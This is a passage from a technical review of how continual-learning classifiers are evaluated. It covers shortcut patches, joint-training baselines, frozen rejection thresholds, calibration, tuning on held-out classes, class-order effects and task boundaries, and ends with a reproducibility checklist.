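| CN-DPM (separate network parts) | 91.15 → 44.76 | 89.34 → 45.92 | −2.97 |

The methods can't be ranked from the table, because the patch was on 50% of the class's images for the replay methods and on 90% for the others. For ER and GDumb, the final difference is not much larger than the variation between runs. The results for OWM, AOP and iCaRL are much clearer. CN-DPM showed no sign of the effect, perhaps because its separate parts keep later classes from overwriting earlier ones.

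Guo and colleagues suggest that the network comes to rely on the patch as a sign of the class, that the continual learning method then protects this feature at the expense of the digit's shape, and that learning similar digits later overwrites what the network knew about the shape. The timing fits this explanation. In a version that replaced the patch with subtle changes computed to mislead a network, accuracy on 3s fell from 88.62% after the network learned 4s to 50.64% after it learned 5s. It fell again from 37.91% to 24.80% when the network learned 8s. In a separate network's features, 5s and 8s overlapped more with clean 3s than other digits did.

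Guo and colleagues greatly reduced the damage by training the network to reject an extra class of random noise images before it learned the ten digits. Final accuracy with the patch rose from 51.90% to 85.17%, close to the 86.31% without the patch. They tried this with only one method on handwritten digits, so it may not work as well for photographs.

The patch had a negligible effect on networks trained on all ten digits together, without continual learning. The damage must therefore come from learning the digits in sequence and not just from flawed training images.

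### Joint training at every step

A joint-training reference is just as important for the two accuracy matrices. Masana, Liu and colleagues (2020) warn in *Class-incremental learning* that the usual forgetting measure wrongly includes the effect of having more classes to choose from.

More classes can widen the gap too. A model trained only on cats and dogs may recognise a dog in fog from its outline, but the outline is much less helpful once wolves and foxes are also possible answers. To allow for this, a tester can train a joint model at each step on all the classes so far, and test it on both ordinary and shifted images. Chaudhry and colleagues use such models to measure intransigence on the newest task, but a tester can also use them for older tasks.

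Here is task 2 from the invented run, with a joint-training reference added. Each pair again gives ordinary accuracy, then shifted accuracy.

| | After task 2 | After task 3 | Ordinary fall | Initial gap | Final gap | Growth of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continual model | 85 / 70 | 65 / 40 | 20 | 15 | 25 | 10 |
| Joint training | 88 / 76 | 84 / 68 | 4 | 12 | 16 | 4 |

The gap grew by 10 points for the continual model and by 4 with joint training, so only 6 points of the growth are due to learning in sequence. A tester who trained the joint reference only at the end would compare the final gaps of 25 and 16 points and might conclude that the continual model had lost 9 points of robustness, even though 3 of those points were already there when it learned the task.

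A correction that takes less compute is to ignore the model's outputs for classes it learned later. Soutif-Cormerais, Masana and colleagues (2021) did this for ordinary images in *On the importance of cross-task features for class-incremental learning*. For example, to measure how well a model still handled the problem it faced after task 2, they tested it on the classes from tasks 1 and 2 and let it choose only among those. On CIFAR-100 with ten tasks and 20 stored images per class, the usual measure gave 28.8 points of forgetting and theirs gave 0.4. They conclude that forgetting is not the main cause of falling accuracy in this setting.

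This correction probably removes too much. If a model labels every cat "cow" because it favours recent classes, ignoring "cow" may turn all those errors into correct answers. With only two stored images per class, the usual measure gave 81.6 points of forgetting and the corrected one gave 4.0. Yet a model with access to all the earlier data reached 66.8% accuracy on all 100 classes, so the larger number of classes can't explain most of the 81.6-point loss. A tester could apply the correction to both matrices without further training, but it doesn't replace joint training.

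Joint training does not always give the best possible result either. In few-shot benchmarks, a jointly trained model is biased towards the classes from the first task, which have far more images. Kim, Hwang and colleagues (2025) corrected for this imbalance in *A New Benchmark for Few-Shot Class-Incremental Learning* and raised the joint model's final accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 48.1% to 55.8%.

In their robot experiment, Ruiz and colleagues did not compare their policy with one trained on all ten tasks together. Their policy had trained for 10,000 updates when it finished its first task and 100,000 by the end, always on ordinary scenes. A jointly trained policy might also have become worse in changed scenes after that many updates. If so, the cause would be long training on narrow data, not learning the tasks in sequence. Hu and colleagues included this comparison. On the Spatial suite, success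 on held-out tasks rose by 5.6 points with sequential training but fell by 0.3 points with joint training.

The main obstacle is compute. With ten equal tasks, training a joint model at every step means training on 55 tasks' worth of data, compared with 10 for a single model at the end. The first joint model is the same as the continual one, which reduces the total to 54. A tester with less compute could train joint models only after tasks 5 and 10, using 15 tasks' worth of data. This would still provide a full comparison for tasks 1 and 5, the two whose starting points have a reference.

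## Setting thresholds, tuning methods and ordering classes

Even with suitable test images and a joint-training reference, the ranking of methods can depend on how the tester sets the rejection threshold, tunes the methods and orders the classes. Some of these choices change results by more than the usual gap between methods.

### Freezing the threshold

FPR95 sets a new threshold from the test images at every step, but a deployed system has to choose its threshold before the inputs arrive. A system that keeps held-out images of every learned class can reset the threshold after each task and get nearly the same result as FPR95. But many continual learners store few or no old images, and an operator may leave an early threshold in place.

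In a stricter test, the tester sets the threshold once, on held-out images of the classes learned so far, and then keeps it fixed. At later steps, the tester records how many images the system accepts from those old classes, classes it has learned since, and classes it never learns. The table gives the percentage of images accepted in an invented example where all tasks are the same size and the tester sets the threshold after task 2.

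| | Tasks 1 and 2 | Tasks 3 to 5 | Unknown classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| After task 2 | 95 | – | 40 |
| After task 5, frozen threshold | 60 | 97 | 30 |
| After task 5, threshold reset as for FPR95 | 89 | 99 | 65 |

With the frozen threshold, the system accepts fewer unknown images than before, but it also rejects 40% of the images from tasks 1 and 2. FPR95 rises from 40% to 65%, which shows that known and unknown images have become harder to separate, but it doesn't measure how many known images the frozen threshold rejects.

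ElAraby and colleagues measured the kind of drift that makes a frozen threshold fail. They trained iCaRL on CIFAR-10 in five tasks and tracked the energy scores of images from the first task. The mean score was about 18 when the model learned that task and fell to about 6 after the last one, while unknown images scored about 6 to 8. A threshold of 12 would probably accept most of the first task's images at the start and reject most of them at the end, even though the model still classified them accurately.

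AUROC for the first task also fell, by 35 points, so an ordinary test would have revealed a problem. But if every score, known and unknown, had fallen by 12, AUROC and FPR95 would not have changed, because the scores would have stayed in the same order. A frozen threshold would still have rejected almost everything.

To correct the drift, ElAraby and colleagues calculate a separate energy score for each task's classes. In the simpler version of their method, TOOD, they shift each score so that its average on stored images of that task matches the newest task's average. They then use the highest shifted score. This raised average AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 61.2% to 69.3% for Dark Experience Replay, a replay method, but only from 65.9% to 66.5% for iCaRL.

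Using the newest task as the reference does not affect AUROC. It would affect results at a frozen threshold, because the reference changes after every task and shifts all the scores. An operator who freezes the threshold would also need to keep the reference from the step at which the threshold was set.

A threshold's accuracy also depends on which images are used to set it, and how many. TOOD takes its averages from replay images when a method stores them, but the model has trained on those images and probably gives them higher scores than new images of the same classes. A threshold set to accept 95% of the replay images would then reject more than 5% of new images from known classes. If held-out images are used instead, the true acceptance rate of a 95% threshold has a standard error of about 2 percentage points with 100 images and about 0.7 points with 1,000.

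Ma, Zou and Liu (2025) point out in *An Online Statistical Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that research on detection has focused on scores and neglected the decision rules applied to them. Their method treats the decisions as a sequence of statistical tests and controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the inputs it flags. *Exploring Open-world Continual Learning with Knowns-Unknowns Knowledge Transfer* (2025) describes a learner that uses artificial samples to set a separate threshold for each task.

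### Statistical tests instead of a threshold

*H2ST*, which Liu, Zhao and Guo presented at CVPR 2025, replaces the threshold with a series of statistical tests. For each learned task, a small classifier uses the main network's features to distinguish stored images of that task from incoming images. If the incoming images belong to the task, the classifier should do no better than guessing. The system assigns the current image to that task if the confidence interval for the classifier's accuracy on recent images contains 50%. Otherwise it tests the next task, and it rejects the image if no task fits.

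The method still needs a significance level, which works much like a threshold. If a classifier gets 60 of its last 100 predictions right, the 95% confidence interval runs from 49.7% to 69.7%. This includes 50%, so the system accepts the image. A 90% interval excludes 50%, so the system would move on to the next task. The number of recent images matters too, because more images give a narrower interval. The paper doesn't state the significance level or the number of images. Pooling recent images should work best when images from the same task arrive together. In a stream that alternates between cats and cars, the decision about a car would partly depend on the cats before it.

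Liu and colleagues (not the group that studied robot policies) report F1, the harmonic mean of the share of accepted images that are known and the share of known images that are accepted. On CIFAR-100 with five tasks and experience replay, H2ST averaged an F1 of 84.21%, compared with 56.11% for MORE and 54.31% for maximum softmax probability. The researchers used the correct labels to choose thresholds for the competing methods, which should have helped those methods. But accepting every image would score 52.9% on this test, so the competing methods did little better than having no detector.

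H2ST's results depend heavily on the mix of images. The table shows its F1 on CIFAR-100, averaged over two replay methods, beside the F1 of a system that accepts every image. Each learned task supplies known images for two successive tests.

| Unknown images per test | Known images per task | H2ST | Accepting everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 4,000 | 52.94 | 86.7 |
| 4,000 | 3,000 | 68.18 | 71.3 |
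| 6,000 | 2,000 | 87.09 | 52.9 |
| 8,000 | 1,000 | 91.32 | 30.0 |

In the first two rows, H2ST does worse than accepting everything. Liu and colleagues explain that the system trains on the unknown images it detects, once someone has labelled them, so having fewer of these images weakens both the model and the detector. H2ST also needs enough stored images. With experience replay on CIFAR-100, F1 was 31.31% with 40 stored images per task and 92.18% with 300. H2ST therefore looks promising for streams with many new images and a fairly large memory, but users still have to choose settings.

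### Calibrated confidence

If a model's confidence matched its accuracy, a threshold on confidence would have a clear meaning for known classes. Of the known images to which the model gave 80% confidence, it would label 80% correctly. Li, Piccoli and colleagues tested whether this holds in *Calibration of Continual Learning Models*. They sorted predictions into ten bins by confidence and calculated the expected calibration error:

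calibration error = Σ (share of predictions in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − mean confidence in the bin|

They also tried to correct the confidence with methods such as vector scaling, which multiplies each logit by its own learned factor and adds a constant. They fitted these corrections after every task on held-out images from the current task, either alone or together with stored held-out images from earlier tasks. The table shows results on Split CIFAR-100 after the last task, in percent.

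| Method | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 64.37 | 14.60 |
| Replay | 40.39 | 38.42 |
| Replay, vector scaling on current task | 35.00 | 50.11 |
| Replay, vector scaling with stored images | 46.82 | 26.04 |
| DER++ | 35.18 | 36.45 |
| DER++, vector scaling on current task | 23.30 | 34.64 |
| DER++, vector scaling with stored images | 34.26 | 9.59 |

Replay's calibration error of 38.42% must come mainly from overconfidence, because its accuracy is about 40% and a purely underconfident model would need an average confidence of only about 2% to produce that error. Correcting the confidence using only current-task images made replay's calibration worse, while adding stored images improved calibration for both methods. An operator who resets a rejection threshold using only the newest classes can expect a similar problem.

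A low calibration error isn't enough by itself. Temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one learned number, reduced the calibration error of replay with stored images to 14.63%, about the same as joint training. But accuracy fell to 15.26% and varied widely between runs. Temperature scaling can't change the predicted class of a finished model, but Li and colleagues kept the learned temperature in place while training on later tasks, so it could affect what the model learned.

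Calibration error also says nothing about unknown classes, because the test contains only known ones.

### Tuning on the sequence used for scoring

Continual learning methods have hyperparameters, settings such as the learning rate or distillation strength. Researchers usually try several values on the full task sequence, keep the best, and report its result on that same sequence. A deployed system can't do this because its later tasks haven't happened yet. In *Hyperparameters in Continual Learning*, Cha and Cho (2024) add that most studies have chosen the values using the test images.

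Cha and Cho instead tuned on one set of classes and scored on another. They split CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100 each into two halves of 50 classes. The model learned either ten tasks of five classes, or 25 classes followed by five tasks of five. For each algorithm, they tried 30 random combinations of settings with five class orders each, for a total of 150 training runs. They kept the combination with the highest harmonic mean of final accuracy and average incremental accuracy, then used it on the other half with five more class orders.

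In about 5,000 runs, including some with pretrained models, most leading algorithms failed to match their reported performance. Accuracy on 50 classes isn't directly comparable with accuracy on 100, so it's more useful to check whether a newer method keeps its lead over older ones.

Cha and Cho also applied settings tuned on CIFAR to ImageNet. This is a harder test, but it changes the image size and the network as well as the classes, so a poor result may only show that the two networks need different learning rates.

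Choosing the best of many noisy results can create apparent progress even when no setting is better than another. Suppose all 30 combinations are equally good and their results vary with a standard deviation of one point. The best one will look about two points better than it is. A team that tries 30 settings for its own method and one for an older method could report a two-point lead even if the methods are equally good. Averaging each combination over five class orders reduces this error to about 0.9 points.

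The same problem arises when researchers tune a detector on the unknown images used to score it. TOOD, for example, has an optional term that rewards a large gap between the two highest task scores. ElAraby and colleagues set the term's weight to 0.5 in all their main experiments. They supported this choice with a sweep in which iCaRL did best near 0.5 and BiC did best at 0. Using one weight for every method leaves less room for tuning, but it would be safer to choose the weight on different classes and unknown images from those used for scoring.

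Cha and Cho's split also works for rejection, provided the tester doesn't use classes from the scoring half as unknowns during tuning. Otherwise, the settings would be adapted to classes that should be new. On CIFAR-100, the tester could tune with 40 learned classes and 10 unknown ones, then score with the other 50 classes, split the same way.

### Easy and hard class orders

Most papers report an average over three to five random class orders. In *The Lie of the Average*, Lai, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested how much variation between orders this can hide. There are about 10⁹² ways to divide 100 classes into ten tasks of ten, so they used only six classes in three tasks of two. This gives 90 possible orders, few enough to train a model on each.

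The paper that introduces EDGE, a protocol for choosing class orders, compares the full range of final accuracies with the ranges found by EDGE and by three random orders. EDGE uses CLIP to turn class names into vectors and measures how similar they are. It then builds a hard order and an easy order, and adds one random order. In the hard order, similar classes such as apples and pears share a task, and each task is followed by a dissimilar one. In the easy order, similar classes go into different tasks, and similar tasks follow each other.

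The table gives the lowest and highest accuracies on the six CIFAR-100 classes. The top two methods use pretrained models.

| Method | All 90 orders | Three random orders | EDGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2P | 71.83–92.50 | 83.83–87.33 | 72.83–92.00 |
| RanPAC | 98.50–98.83 | 98.67–98.83 | 98.67–98.83 |
| iCaRL | 36.33–53.33 | 43.00–43.00 | 38.50–43.33 |
| EWC | 12.50–39.00 | 26.17–27.50 | 12.50–28.17 |
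| DER (network expansion) | 16.83–45.50 | 24.17–34.17 | 26.35–41.33 |

L2P's accuracy varied by more than 20 points across all 90 class orders but by only 3.5 across the three random ones. EDGE came within a point of L2P's highest and lowest accuracies. For DER, however, EDGE was further from the lowest accuracy than the random orders were. EWC's lowest accuracy was higher than DER's across the random orders, but lower across all 90.

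Some of this gap is unavoidable, because three random draws from a normal distribution cover, on average, only about a third of the range of 90 draws. Lai and colleagues also calculate the variance by dividing by three instead of two, which makes it a third too low on average. Random orders don't systematically raise or lower the mean, although an average of three can easily be several points off, while EDGE's average depends heavily on two deliberately extreme orders. A tester could use random orders for the mean and standard deviation, then add EDGE's easy and hard orders to estimate the range.

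The 20-point spread probably doesn't carry over to the full CIFAR-100 benchmark, where the effects of individual classes partly average out. Lai and colleagues found that EDGE gave a wider range than random orders in nearly all cases on full benchmarks, but nobody can check how close that range came to the true extremes.

#### When later classes are the unknowns

Class order affects what the model has learned at each step. It also changes which unknowns the model is tested on if they are drawn from later classes rather than outside datasets. This is true whether the unknowns come from the next task alone, as with Udayangani and colleagues, or from all later tasks, as in *Buffer-free Class-Incremental Learning with Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025).

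A class order that makes classification harder may also make it easier to reject classes the model hasn't learned. Suppose each CIFAR-100 task contains two complete groups of related classes, such as all five kinds of tree, which is similar to EDGE's hard order. At every step, the classes not yet taught have no close relatives among those already taught, so they should be easier to reject. If the tester instead spreads the five trees across five tasks, the model may classify better but has to reject pines after learning oaks and maples.

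A method's AUROC could rise while its accuracy falls, just because the class order changed. Testers should run every method on the same class orders and report accuracy and AUROC separately for each order. Testing on classes that the model never learns helps show how much of the change comes from the model, because those classes stay the same in every order.

Repeating an experiment doesn't always vary the class order. ElAraby and colleagues always assign classes to tasks in order of label number, which is alphabetical for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, so the spread over their three runs doesn't include the effect of class order. On ImageNet-1K, related classes have neighboring label numbers, including more than 100 dog breeds in a row, so many tasks contain only dogs.

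### Where one task ends and the next begins

Data that arrives over time has no obvious tasks, so the tester has to decide where to cut it. Filat, Hussain and colleagues (2026) studied this choice in *Temporal Taskification in Streaming Continual Learning*. They used 40 weeks of traffic from a Czech internet provider and trained a model to predict the average connection duration for 100 addresses. They cut the same data into periods of 9, 30 or 44 days, which gives about 31, 9 or 6 tasks.

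The table shows mean squared error and forgetting, both multiplied by 1,000. Forgetting is a task's final error minus its lowest earlier error, so lower is better for both.

| Method | Error: 9 days | 30 days | 44 days | Forgetting: 9 days | 30 days | 44 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sequential training | 12.58 | 10.58 | 30.38 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 5.71 |
| Replay (ER) | 13.04 | 10.88 | 30.88 | 0.20 | −0.01 | 2.15 |
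| Weight penalty (EWC) | 13.43 | 10.77 | 26.95 | −0.03 | −0.01 | −0.27 |
| Distillation (LwF) | 12.57 | 10.52 | 27.04 | 0.07 | 0.10 | −0.54 |

With 9-day tasks, replay appears to forget more than plain training, but with 44-day tasks it forgets less than half as much as plain training. EWC has the highest error with 9-day tasks and the lowest with 44-day tasks. Some of these differences are small, and the table doesn't show variation between repeated runs, so the exact rankings may not be reliable. The jump in forgetting for plain training is much less likely to be due to run-to-run variation.

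The errors aren't fully comparable across columns, because Filat and colleagues divide the values in each task by the largest value in that task's training data. Moving a boundary can therefore change the scale of the errors as well as what the model learns.

Filat and colleagues also propose a check that requires no training. They move each boundary by up to a day and measure how much the differences between tasks change. The average change was 0.12 for 9-day tasks, 0.08 for 30-day tasks and 0.06 for 44-day tasks. Longer tasks were less sensitive to small shifts, yet the 44-day split gave by far the highest errors. A low value means that nearby boundaries produce similar tasks, but a very different task length could still lead to different conclusions.

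The study covers one forecasting dataset, so the size of the effect in image classification is unknown. A tester using dated photographs would face the same choice, since they could be divided by month or by year. Repeating the comparison with at least two task lengths would show whether the ranking depends on task length.

### What another team needs to know

To reproduce a robustness result, another team needs the following details:

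- The exact classes in each task for every run, as a list. A random seed alone may produce a different order in different software. For dated data, the list should give the task boundaries.
- The starting network, its pretraining data, and any unknown classes that appear in that data.
- The unknown images at each step, including any removed because they show a taught class, and whether the known set includes images that the model misclassifies. Terms such as "near" and "far" need a definition. *Buffer-free Class-Incremental Learning with Out-of-Distribution Detection* uses "far" for all untaught classes, while OpenCIL uses it for certain outside datasets.
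- The type and severity of every change in the shifted images, or the domains and dates used for training and testing.
- The formula for the "known" score, which class counts as positive, and how the paper averages over steps, tasks and datasets.
- The images and the step used to set each threshold, the intended acceptance rate, and whether the threshold later changes. A method based on statistical tests needs its significance level and window size instead.
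- The settings tried for each method, including the older ones, and the classes and unknown images used to choose among them.
- The number of class orders and the number of repeated runs per order, with separate results for each run.
- The steps at which the joint-training reference was trained, and its results on the same test images.

Publishing the logits for every test image at every step would let other teams try new thresholds and many other scores without retraining. For ten-task CIFAR-100 with 10,000 outside images, the logits take up about 44 megabytes per run. Detectors that use features or gradients would still need the saved models.
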